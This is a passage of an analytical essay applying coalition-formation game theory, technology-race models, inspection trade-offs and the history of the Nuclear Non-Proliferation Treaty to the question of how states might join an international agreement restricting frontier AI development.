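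The second case concerns a public good, which benefits all three players no matter who provides it. If all three cooperate, each receives 1. If one leaves, the other two receive 0.25 each if they keep cooperating, while everyone receives 0 if they stop. The two therefore keep cooperating, and the player that left receives 2, more than it would by staying. In both cases, a player's decision to leave depends on whether the others would continue without it. An AI restriction agreement would be more like the second case if the remaining members still wanted to restrict their AI development after one left.

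A state considering leaving can rarely be sure how the others would react. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, a group that might leave assigns probabilities to the ways the rest could regroup. In the public-good case, a player that expected the other two to stay together with probability q would receive 2q on average by leaving and 1 by staying, so it would leave only if q were more than one half.

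The result in the public-good case is wasteful, because the two members and the free-rider receive 2.5 in total, while all three would receive 3 if they cooperated. The two members could offer the free-rider 2.1 to come back and still have 0.45 each, almost twice what they have now. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that if any agreement can be renegotiated, the outcome should be efficient. But the free-rider has bargaining power only while it is outside, and once it returns, another member might leave and demand the same. Their model does not include such renegotiation, and they describe their approach as only one of many.

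The rule for choosing who makes proposals can also affect the outcome. In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (2021), the proposer is chosen at random. Players agree without delay if any set of coalitions would profit from merging, but the result may still be inefficient, and identical players are not always treated equally.

### Joining and leaving step by step

In Bloch's model and in Ray and Vohra's, a coalition is final once it has formed. Grabisch and colleagues instead let countries join or leave a climate agreement one at a time until no country wants to move. The more a country would gain from moving, the more likely it is to move next. In their main example, pollution harms three vulnerable countries but not a fourth.

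If leaving costs nothing, every path ends with two of the three vulnerable countries as members. The third does better as a free-rider, and the invulnerable country gains nothing from cleaner air. As in the ten-state game, the path determines which countries end up as members but not how many. More productive economies are more likely to start an agreement, and so more likely to end up in it. Among the paths that countries with foresight would accept by the paper's criterion, the two most productive vulnerable countries end up as the members about 46% of the time, and the two least productive about 20% of the time.

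The order also changes the number of members if a country that leaves loses at least 1.424, for instance through damage to its reputation. If a vulnerable country joins first, one other vulnerable country follows and the agreement stops at two members, as before. If the invulnerable country joins first, all four countries join.

The difference arises because members choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, so an invulnerable member cuts its pollution for the sake of the vulnerable ones. It emits 3 units when it is the only member, 2.25 with one vulnerable partner, and about 1.3 with three. Each vulnerable country gains by joining because the invulnerable member then cuts more. The invulnerable country's payoff, before any sharing of the gains, falls from 4.5 to about 3.08. It would like to leave, but the exit cost of 1.424 is just enough to stop it.

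The invulnerable country's reason for going first is much less clear. The model sets every country's payoff to zero before an agreement exists, so this country appears to gain 4.5 by forming an agreement with itself as the only member, even though its emissions and income are the same as with no agreement. Grabisch and colleagues propose a way of sharing the gains that gives it exactly 4.5 once all four countries have joined, so it neither gains nor loses overall.

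For AI, the invulnerable country corresponds to a government that sees little danger in frontier AI but has developers it could restrain. If such a government joined first and found it hard to leave, governments more worried about the risk would have a strong reason to follow. But it is also among the least likely to volunteer, and it would be even more cautious if leaving were hard. Founders who wanted it to go first would probably have to offer it more than compensation for its losses.

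### Paying states according to when they join

Founders might offer each new member benefits equal to the value it adds by joining. This seems fair, and founders never give more than the value the agreement gains. But it gives states a reason to wait if later members add more than earlier ones, as they would if one unrestricted developer could undo everyone else's restraint.

*Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (Lim, 2026) studies such payments in a general model of coalitions. One of the players still outside is picked at random and can either join at once or let another outsider go first. Suppose there are three players, and the first to join adds 1, the second 3 and the third 8. The first would receive 1. By waiting, it would end up second or third with equal probability and receive 5.5 on average, so nobody wants to go first. Once somebody has joined, neither of the other two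 wants to go next, because the second receives 3 and the third receives 8.

Lim shows that this happens whenever contributions never fall as the coalition grows and at least one rises. In those games, if each player received the average of its contributions over all possible orders, no group could do better by breaking away. The final division can therefore be stable even though the payments leading to it make players hold out. If contributions fall as the coalition grows, players gain nothing by waiting, and the simple rule works.

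As a remedy, Lim proposes that later entrants give part of their payment to those who joined before them. He looks for the smallest change to the original payments that makes joining at once worthwhile at every stage and keeps each player's average payment over all joining orders the same. With two players, the second player gives half the difference between their contributions to the first, so both end up with the same amount.

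With three players, let u be the increase from the first contribution to the second, and w the increase from the second to the third. The size of w relative to u determines the transfers:

| Case | Second entrant gives the first | Third entrant gives each earlier entrant |
|---|---|---|
| w greater than u/2 | u/2 | (u + 2w)/6 |
| w at most u/2 | (2u + w)/5 | 2(2u + w)/15 |

With contributions of 1, 3 and 8, u is 2 and w is 5, so the first row applies. The second entrant gives 1 to the first, and the third gives 2 to each of the others. All three end up with 4, and nobody gains by waiting.

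The second row applies if most of the increase comes early. With contributions of 1, 8 and 9, u is 7 and w is 1. The second entrant gives 3 to the first, and the third gives 2 to each of the others. The first ends up with 6, the second with 7 and the third with 5. A player offered first place could take 6 or wait for an equal chance of 7 or 5, so it has no reason to wait. Once one player has joined, joining second is strictly better than joining last. Lim's rule doesn't equalise the payments here, because that would change them more than necessary.

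In this model, the order of joining affects what players receive and how long they hold out, but not who becomes a member, because all of them have committed to joining eventually. Real states, however, can refuse permanently. If an agreement cannot enter into force without a particular state, as the Kyoto Protocol could not without Russia's ratification, that state can demand more than Lim's formula would give it.

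The remedy also assumes that states can divide the value of an accession like money. But much of what a restriction agreement produces is safety, which a late joiner cannot transfer to the founders, so it would have to transfer something else, such as cash or chips. The first state to join would also have to trust later members to make their transfers. In the example with contributions of 1, 3 and 8, three of the first state's four units come from later members.

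## How uncertainty and secrecy affect the decision to join

The models in the last two sections assume that governments know what they would gain by joining. A government considering an AI restriction agreement would have to guess how dangerous frontier AI is, how far its rivals have got, and whether other states will join and keep their promises. Better information about these things sometimes makes an agreement harder to reach.

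### Learning about the danger before joining

Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, compared governments that learn about the damage from pollution before they join a treaty with governments that must decide without knowing. Learning first could change the number of members considerably, and it generally lowered the total welfare that the agreement achieved.

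The ten-state example, in which restraint costs a state 3.5 and gives every state a benefit of 1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefit is really either 0.4 or 1.6, with equal probability. States that decide before finding out act on the average of 1, so four join as before. If they find out first, the number of members depends on what they learn:

| What states know when they join | Members | Total gain for all ten states |
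|---|---|---|
| Only the average benefit, 1 | 4 | 26 |
| The benefit is 1.6 | 3 | 37.5 |
| The benefit is 0.4 | 9 | 4.5 |

Learning raises average membership from four to six but lowers the average total gain from 26 to 21. Alarming news shrinks the agreement because three members are then enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the other states can free-ride on them.

States may also learn which of them gain from restraint. Suppose five states gain 2 each time any state restrains itself and the other five gain nothing, but no state knows which group it belongs to. Each expects to gain 1 whenever a state restrains itself, so four join. If the states know their groups beforehand, the five that gain nothing refuse to join. Restraint is worthwhile for the other five once two of them join, so only two do, and the total gain falls from 26 to 13.

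Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) are less pessimistic in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements*. They find learning does harm mainly when it reveals how the benefits are distributed, and that payments between countries can then help. In the example, the two members could pay the five states that would otherwise gain nothing to join them. With seven members, the two payers would gain 10.5 each before any payments, and the other five would each need a little over 3.5 to cover their costs. Each payer would keep almost 1.75, compared with 0.5 with only two members. Neither payer would profit by leaving, because restraint would then no longer be worthwhile for the other six.

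Uncertainty is a reason to negotiate an AI agreement early, before any government knows whether its own developers will take the lead. But governments would find out eventually, and those with the most to lose might then withdraw. Joining early helps only if leaving has serious consequences or if payments compensate the states that turn out to lose.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Cooperation is much easier if states know exactly how much restraint will prevent a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is also bad enough, according to Barrett, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

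Suppose a catastrophe will cost each of the ten states 10 unless at least eight of them restrain themselves, at a cost of 3.5 each. If seven others are doing so, the eighth can pay 3.5 to avoid a loss of 10, so it has no reason to free-ride. It makes no difference if the catastrophe might cost either 5 or 15, because the average is still 10. (No restraint at all is also stable, as in the weakest-link example.)

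Now suppose the required number is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each state's restraint then lowers the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 1 to every state. This is the same game as the original ten-state example, in which a treaty keeps only four members.

A little uncertainty about how many states are needed to prevent catastrophe does not make a state leave, but more can. If eight states have joined and the required number is equally likely to be seven or eight, a state that leaves raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to one half. Leaving saves it 3.5 but adds an expected loss of 5, so it stays. If the number is equally likely to be six, seven or eight, the expected loss is only about 3.3. A state that decides for itself would then leave, and the others would follow.

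*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested these predictions in the laboratory with groups of ten. Players could propose a group target and pledge an amount before deciding how much to contribute towards avoiding a shared loss. When they knew the threshold their total contributions had to reach, cooperation was "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no real difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. A later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), varied how uncertain the threshold was. Theory predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and the players' behaviour changed sharply around that level.

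The experiments also suggest that promises are less reliable when the threshold is unknown. Groups that knew the threshold largely contributed what they had proposed and pledged. Groups that did not know it pledged less than they had proposed and contributed less than they had pledged. Related experiments found that players cooperated least when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was, although groups did better if some players signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

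Frontier AI is much more like the case in which the threshold is unknown. A treaty can set a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but nobody knows how much compute a system that escapes human control would need. If these experiments are a guide, research that narrows down where the danger begins would help an agreement more than research on how bad a catastrophe would be. However, the experiments tested people playing for small sums, while governments have experts, allies and years to negotiate.

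### Knowing how far rivals have got

Governments also have to judge what would happen without an agreement, which depends partly on how close their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state must give up one unit of performance for each unit of safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster for both states. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two states.

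The better performer does not always win. If state i performs at level kᵢ and state j at kⱼ, the probability that i wins is

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

The number m measures the race's decisiveness, or how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

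Learning about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken. But when they discover that they are close, they cut back on safety to get ahead. In the paper's main numerical example, in which η is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The race is always at least as safe when states don't know even their own capability as when each knows only its own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks.

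In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.09 gives a 90% chance of disaster, a lead of 0.45 gives 50%, and a lead of 0.9 or more gives 0%.

The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the United States hurry by showing it how close the two countries were in space technology. They contrast this with Soviet boasts about long-range missiles, which the United States could not verify. American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But these examples mostly show how fast states built things, while the model's main result is about the risk of accidents.

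The model does not include an agreement, but its payoffs show what one would be worth. Take the extreme case again, with a lead of 0.09, and suppose both states promise to be fully safe:

| | Leader receives | Laggard receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Both are fully safe | 1 | 0.10 |
| The laggard secretly cuts its safety just enough to win | about 0.09 | about 0.91 |

In this model, the states that most need an agreement also have the most reason to break it. Both states receive ten times as much from the agreement as from the race, but the laggard could get about nine times more than that by cheating. With a lead of 0.9 or more, neither racing nor cheating would be worthwhile, so the agreement would add nothing.

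Founders could offer the laggard something in return for its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether it can prevent a race depends on how far the laggard is behind.

Nobody knows how decisive a race for frontier AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is an iteration of an existing one and states can see how effort turns into success. If training compute continues to predict capability fairly well, AI may fit that description, and publishing how close the leading states are could make an unrestricted race more dangerous. In their model, states also spend less on safety if the loser's tests can cause a disaster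 too, as they probably could with AI, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

### Guessing whether others will join

A state may favour an agreement but hold back because it doubts that others will join. This problem gets worse quickly if every state must consent. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) analyses it for bodies where every member has a veto, such as the meetings of the parties to the Antarctic Treaty.

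Suppose N states are considering a proposal that passes only if nobody vetoes it. Passage is worth b to each state, while a veto gives the state that casts it a smaller amount s, whatever the others do. Each state believes that each of the other N − 1 will refrain from a veto with probability q, independently of one another. The probability that all of them refrain is q multiplied by itself N − 1 times, so going along with the proposal pays if

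b·qᴺ⁻¹ ≥ s.

If q is one half, each additional state halves the chance of success, and the benefit needed to make up for this doubles. With two states, b must be at least twice s. The required confidence also rises if the benefit stays fixed:

| States whose consent is needed | Benefit needed if q is one half | Confidence in each other state needed if b is 2s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2s | 50% |
| 3 | 4s | 71% |
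| 5 | 16s | 84% |
| 10 | 512s | 93% |
| 29 | about 270 million s | 98% |

The last row corresponds to the 29 states with a veto at the Antarctic meetings. If each state has only 50% confidence in each of the 28 others, no realistic benefit is large enough to justify joining, but at 98% confidence a benefit of twice s is enough. Building confidence is therefore far more effective than increasing the benefit.

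A state goes along with a treaty by ratifying it, and s is what the state loses if it ratifies and the agreement fails. An entry-into-force threshold can make s very small. The calculation matters more if a state has to act first, for example by halting its training runs while others are still deciding.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina acknowledge that the assumption that states decide independently is also very strong. If the other states all follow the same lead, and are equally likely to all join or all refuse, a benefit of 2s is enough for any number of states. Many governments might similarly wait to see what the United States and China do about AI. The problem would then be closer to one with two states than one with 29, and those two would have good reason to decide first.

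The Antarctic record shows that many states can agree even when each has a veto. In a sample of proposals made since 1991, the parties adopted 80% of revisions to existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of new arrangements. This gap has several possible explanations, one being that many revisions were scheduled reviews. Adoption also does not always lead to action. Binding measures on tourism insurance and environmental liability, adopted in 2004 and 2005, are still not in force.

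In computer simulations by van Elteren and Kleshnina, groups that grew from 12 members to 29 passed more proposals than groups that started with 29. They still passed few, and fewer as they grew. Small groups that had learned to agree did worse after admitting new members than they would have alone. Groups of 29 whose members started with a workable strategy passed every proposal. In these simulations, what members expected of one another mattered more than the order in which they joined.

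### When inspections expose a state to attack

After joining, states still have to know whether the others are complying. Inspections can help them find out, but can also reveal a state's weaknesses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to show enough of a state's arming to prove that it is complying, without showing so much that it endangers the state's security. They find evidence of this problem in Iraq's dealings over its weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

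Suppose a state has ten missile bases. Its rival will trust it only after inspecting eight, but the state believes that a rival that knew the layout of more than five could destroy its forces in a surprise attack. No number of inspections satisfies both sides, so they reach no agreement, even if the state intends to comply and both would prefer fewer missiles. Refusing inspectors is therefore weak evidence that a state plans to cheat.

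For AI, the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on what inspectors need to see. The locations of large data centres may not be very secret. The layout of their power supply, cooling and networks would be more useful to an attacker, and access to the computers could help a spy steal a model. Counting chips or measuring electricity use probably reveals less than examining the software running on the chips. Restrictions on research may be especially hard to verify safely, because an inspector who can recognise forbidden research can also learn from it.

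In the joining condition, inspections lower the value of membership for the state that admits the inspectors, while the other members gain assurance. A state with nothing worth attacking risks little by accepting inspections, but its compliance matters least to the others. What states learn from inspections would also outlast the agreement. If two states with similar capabilities withdrew after years of inspections, they would begin a race knowing how close their capabilities were, which is the most dangerous situation in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when the race is decisive.

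### Whether other states would help a threatened member

A state that restricts its AI development may also worry about facing a stronger rival alone. Whether others would help depends on how they interpret the threat. In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) study an aggressor facing two potential victims. Everyone knows the first victim is the more attractive target, but only the aggressor knows whether it also wants to attack the second. Resisting together is better for the victims than surrendering, but resisting alone is worse. The second victim therefore helps if it thinks it is likely enough to be next.

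In one of the paper's examples, the second victim helps the first if the probability of being next is above 60%. The aggressor's gains from the two victims are random draws between 0 and 1, with the larger gain coming from the first victim. If attacking causes the aggressor a loss of c, and everyone expects the first victim to surrender, an attack on the first victim implies that the second will be next with probability (1 − c)/(1 + c), which is 67% if c is 0.2 and 33% if c is 0.5. When c is larger, an attack looks more like a special grievance against the first victim, so the second is more inclined to stay out. The probability is exactly 60% when c is 0.25, and as c rises past that point, attacks can jump from never happening to happening about 94% of the time.

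A treaty can change this inference. Suppose c is 0.2, so the second victim would help the first and no attack takes place. The aggressor then signs a neutrality treaty with the second victim that imposes a penalty of 0.1 (a tenth of what a conquered state loses) on either of them for fighting the other. If the first victim is attacked, the probability that the second is next falls from 67% to 51%, while the minimum probability at which the second would help rises from 60% to 70%. The second victim therefore stays out, and the first surrenders. The aggressor now attacks the first victim 96% of the time and the second 49% of the time, so a treaty meant to protect the second victim makes it less safe.

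A collective-defence treaty between the victims has the opposite effect, because it penalises a state that refuses to help. If c is 0.5, then without the penalty the second victim would stay out and the aggressor would attack the first victim 75% of the time. A penalty of just over 27% of the loss from conquest is enough to make the second victim help, which deters every attack. These figures assume that when several outcomes are possible, the one best for the aggressor occurs, so they show how much a treaty could change rather than what usually happens.

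Che and colleagues do not discuss AI, but treaties like those they study could affect who joins a restriction agreement. If a powerful outsider promised not to use its AI systems against a middle power, the middle power would have less reason to defend the agreement's members, and other states might then be more reluctant to join. Founders could respond by promising to defend any member that an outsider threatens or coerces. This promise would be most valuable to states that fear falling behind militarily, and it would become more credible as stronger states joined.

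When the model includes a third victim that may later defend the second, the second becomes less willing to help the first. A state with a strong ally may likewise see less need to defend the other members of an AI agreement.

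## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968 to today

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the model for several AI proposals, including Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Nearly every state has joined it, although it lets only five members keep nuclear weapons and requires the rest to forgo them.

### The bargain and the threshold

The *1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help making them. It also accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that it is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return, it gets access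 to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but with no deadline.

The cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so no state could rush to test a bomb and qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. A state that built a bomb after the cut-off can join only by giving it up.

A 2003 status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes the treaty's entry-into-force rule, which required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories. The treaty met this requirement on 5 March 1970, when the United States and the Soviet Union both ratified it, so neither superpower was ever bound without the other.

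The Dutch government's treaty database lists 46 states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound from the day it entered into force. Half had ratified in 1968 or 1969, and the other half between January and early March 1970. Ireland ratified on the first possible day, but had no obligations under the treaty for the next twenty months. Most of the 46 had no realistic way of building a bomb, so they gave up little by joining.

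### Who joined, and when

The database gives these dates for some of the states that mattered most:

| State | Signed | Ratified or acceded |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 July 1968 | 27 November 1968 |
| United States, Soviet Union | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 |
| North Korea | – | 12 December 1985 |
| South Africa | – | 10 July 1991 |
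| China | – | 9 March 1992 |
| France | – | 3 August 1992 |
| Ukraine | – | 5 December 1994 |
| Argentina | – | 10 February 1995 |
| Brazil | – | 18 September 1998 |

West Germany and Japan could both have built nuclear weapons, and each ratified the treaty more than five years after signing it. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands ratified on the same day as West Germany. All five belonged to Euratom, a European body that already inspected its members' nuclear sites, and they had wanted to settle how the IAEA would share that work. Their joint ratification resembles the group proposals in Bloch's model, in which a state can agree to join if its partners do too.

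The five ratified a year after India exploded a nuclear device, a test that made officials elsewhere wonder whether the treaty was dead, and three days before the first conference to review the treaty. Either event may have hurried them, but the dates alone are not enough to tell which did.

The database records more than forty new members between 1990 and 1995. Many were new states, such as those that emerged from the Soviet Union. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined. Zambia and Tanzania joined in the two months before South Africa did, and Zimbabwe in the three months after, which suggests some connection within the region but doesn't show who influenced whom. Another eight states joined between January and mid-April 1995, just before a conference at which members would decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years. One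 benefit of joining was a seat at that conference, which only members could have.

France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states 22 years after the treaty took effect. They had little reason to hurry, because the treaty gave that status to any state that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, regardless of when it joined. Accession also stayed open to other states, so joining late did not shut them out.

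India, Israel and Pakistan have never signed the treaty. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would withdraw, suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect, and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. North Korea's legal status under the treaty is still unsettled. The Dutch treaty database records no withdrawal, and official counts of the parties differ by one. The NUS Centre for International Law gives 191 as of May 2026, while *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) gives 190.

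### Argentina and Brazil

Two rivals may each be willing to give up nuclear weapons only if the other does. Suppose each receives 3 if neither has the weapon and 1 if both do. If only one has it, that state receives 2 and the other 0. A state then does better by joining the treaty if it expects its rival to join (3 rather than 2), and by arming if it expects its rival to arm (1 rather than 0). Each rival's membership therefore makes joining more attractive to the other, and both joining and both staying out are stable outcomes.

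Argentina and Brazil both refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory, and both ran uranium enrichment plants that no international inspector visited. In the late 1980s their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In July 1991 the two governments signed an agreement at Guadalajara that limited both to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. In December 1991 they signed a further agreement that brought in the IAEA.

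These agreements are good evidence that each state's restraint depended on the other's, because their texts make the obligations reciprocal. The evidence about the NPT is much weaker. Argentina acceded in February 1995, according to the IAEA's *Communication of 15 February 1995 received from the Permanent Mission of Argentina* (1995), and Brazil acceded three years and seven months later. Argentina's accession may have put pressure on Brazil by leaving it more isolated, but the order of the dates doesn't establish this.

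By then, joining the global treaty required little new restraint from either rival, because their 1991 agreements with each other had already ruled out nuclear weapons and opened all their nuclear sites to inspection.

### India and Pakistan

India's decision not to sign the treaty depended on China as well as Pakistan. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The treaty would have let China keep its weapons while India gave up the option of building any.

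In the example above, suppose having the weapon is worth an extra 3 to India because it deters China. If Pakistan joins, India gets 5 by arming and 3 by joining. If Pakistan arms, India gets 4 by arming and 0 by joining. India therefore stays out whatever Pakistan does, and Pakistan stays out too because it expects this. India would also turn down an offer for both to join, because it gets 4 when both are armed and 3 when neither is.

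The diplomatic record broadly fits this pattern. Pakistan proposed in 1979, and again in later years, that it and India join the treaty simultaneously, and India refused. These proposals show that Pakistan officially tied its membership to India's. They are weaker evidence of what Pakistan would have done if India had accepted, since a government that expects a refusal risks little by making the offer.

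India's nuclear tests also had some influence on Pakistan's weapons programme, but they did not start it. Pakistan began the programme in early 1972, after losing a war to India and before India's first nuclear test in May 1974. That test probably made the programme more urgent. The link is clearer in 1998, when India tested on 11 and 13 May and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

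China's accession in 1992 did not change India's position, because China kept its arsenal. A new member makes a rival more willing to join only if membership restricts what the rival fears. Since 1998, joining would also require both India and Pakistan to dismantle weapons they have tested, so they would give up much more by joining than they would have in 1968.

### Supplier rules and security guarantees

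The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material or equipment to non-nuclear states unless the IAEA can inspect how the buyer uses it. At first this left a large gap, because a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor, accept inspections there, and work on a weapon at another site. India faced even fewer restrictions. It made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s with little more than a promise of peaceful use.

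Exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975. In 1992 the group agreed that its members would sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. American law had set a similar condition since 1978.

The 1992 rule changed the joining condition mainly by lowering w, an outsider's payoff. A state with no interest in weapons now had to accept full inspections to buy a reactor, so it gained almost nothing by staying outside the treaty. A state that wanted the weapon had to give up most nuclear trade. Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspections a few months before the rule, so it can't explain their decision, though pressure from individual suppliers may have contributed.

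Suppliers did not always keep to the policy. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule, letting it import reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. The United States had pressed for the exemption as part of a closer partnership with India. The exemption made it more attractive for India to stay outside the treaty, and it showed other states that a country might be able to have both nuclear weapons and nuclear trade if it was important enough.

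Rewards for members may also have been smaller than the treaty promised. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann's dissertation, found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, while states that had legally renounced them were less likely to receive it. Fuhrmann also examined three cases that his statistical model predicted correctly and ten that it did not. The exceptions suggested that new suppliers behave differently and that oil producers receive more help, but further tests did not significantly support either idea. If the main finding is right, access to technology was a poor incentive for joining, because suppliers often had other reasons to sell.

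Military protection probably mattered more to some of the most capable states. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all relied on the United States to defend them, so they had less to gain from their own nuclear weapons. The United States could also threaten to withhold that protection. Both superpowers used rewards and threats to get some of their allies to sign, so the treaty's membership is partly the result of many separate bargains that do not appear in its text.

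Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons, received a weaker assurance. On the day it joined the treaty, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, which promised to respect its borders but not to defend it. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022, after Ukraine had given up the warheads. A government offered similar assurances today would have good reason to doubt them.

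Members now disagree about guarantees of nuclear protection. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that successive drafts of the 2026 review conference's final document weakened and then dropped a passage on allies under nuclear protection. Less than two months before the conference, France had announced that it would extend nuclear cooperation to eight European partners. Such guarantees can keep the protected states from building their own weapons, but they also make disarmament less likely by giving nuclear-armed members another use for their arsenals.

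### Why some states joined early

In *Leaders and laggards* (2004), a McGill University working paper, the political scientists Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar ask when and why countries sign the NPT. Their account is one of several that emphasise governments' security and economic concerns. The ratification dates partly fit that emphasis. Ireland, Mexico and Canada ratified within a year, while West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil, which had more advanced nuclear industries or closer rivals, took much longer. Canada fits less well because it also had an advanced nuclear industry.

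Governments also considered how well the treaty worked. A state hesitates to give up nuclear weapons unless it expects others to do the same, and a large membership, strong inspections and consistent enforcement all make that more likely. Archival records from Australia, which ratified in 1973, and Switzerland, which ratified in 1977, illustrate this reasoning. On this account, each new member made joining more attractive to others, and strict inspections could attract states as well as deter them.

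### Whether membership restrained anyone

Few members of the treaty have tried to build nuclear weapons, but this could be because most of them never wanted any. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in the bomb and 20 do. All 80 join a treaty, along with 10 of the 20. Half of the interested states in each group, members and outsiders, then start weapons programmes. Only 5 of the 90 members have programmes, compared with 5 of the 10 outsiders, so outsiders appear nine times as likely to seek the bomb even though the treaty had no effect. A fair test would compare members with outsiders only among the interested states, but researchers can't observe interest directly and have to infer it from things like military rivalries and industrial capacity.

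*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes 13 quantitative studies that disagree about the treaty's effect and examines whether statistics can settle the question. Very few states are outside the treaty, and they are poor comparisons for members because the treaty and the supplier rules built around it affect them too.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled the summary of those studies, published their own study in 2016. They tried to separate the treaty's effect from the motives for joining by estimating how inclined each government was to commit itself to treaties in general. After accounting for this, they found that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This answers the objection only to the extent that a government's general willingness to join treaties reflects its interest in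 the bomb.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* summarises two suggested explanations for how the treaty limits proliferation. Inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and make cheating riskier. Domestic politics also helps, for instance because opponents of a weapons programme can appeal to a commitment their country has already made.

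The treaty probably both attracted states that had already decided against the bomb and made it harder for a few others to change their minds. Argentina and Brazil restrained themselves first and joined later. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and South Korea continued one after ratifying in 1975, until the United States pressed it to stop. But CSIS notes that no country has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested.

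### The treaty in 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and their final document needs everyone's agreement. They last adopted one in 2010. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York among 130 states, they failed to agree on one for the third conference in a row.

The main dispute concerned Iran, a member since 1970, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel had attacked. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to a decision, and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". He then sought agreement only on improving the review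 process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Opinions differ on how much these failures show. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional issue and that future ones should not focus on such issues. Wan thinks the dispute over Iran concealed other weaknesses in the draft. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that negotiators had already removed the draft's concerns about North Korea's nuclear programme and its direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026. It also gives an estimate that nine states held 12,241 warheads in January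 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian.

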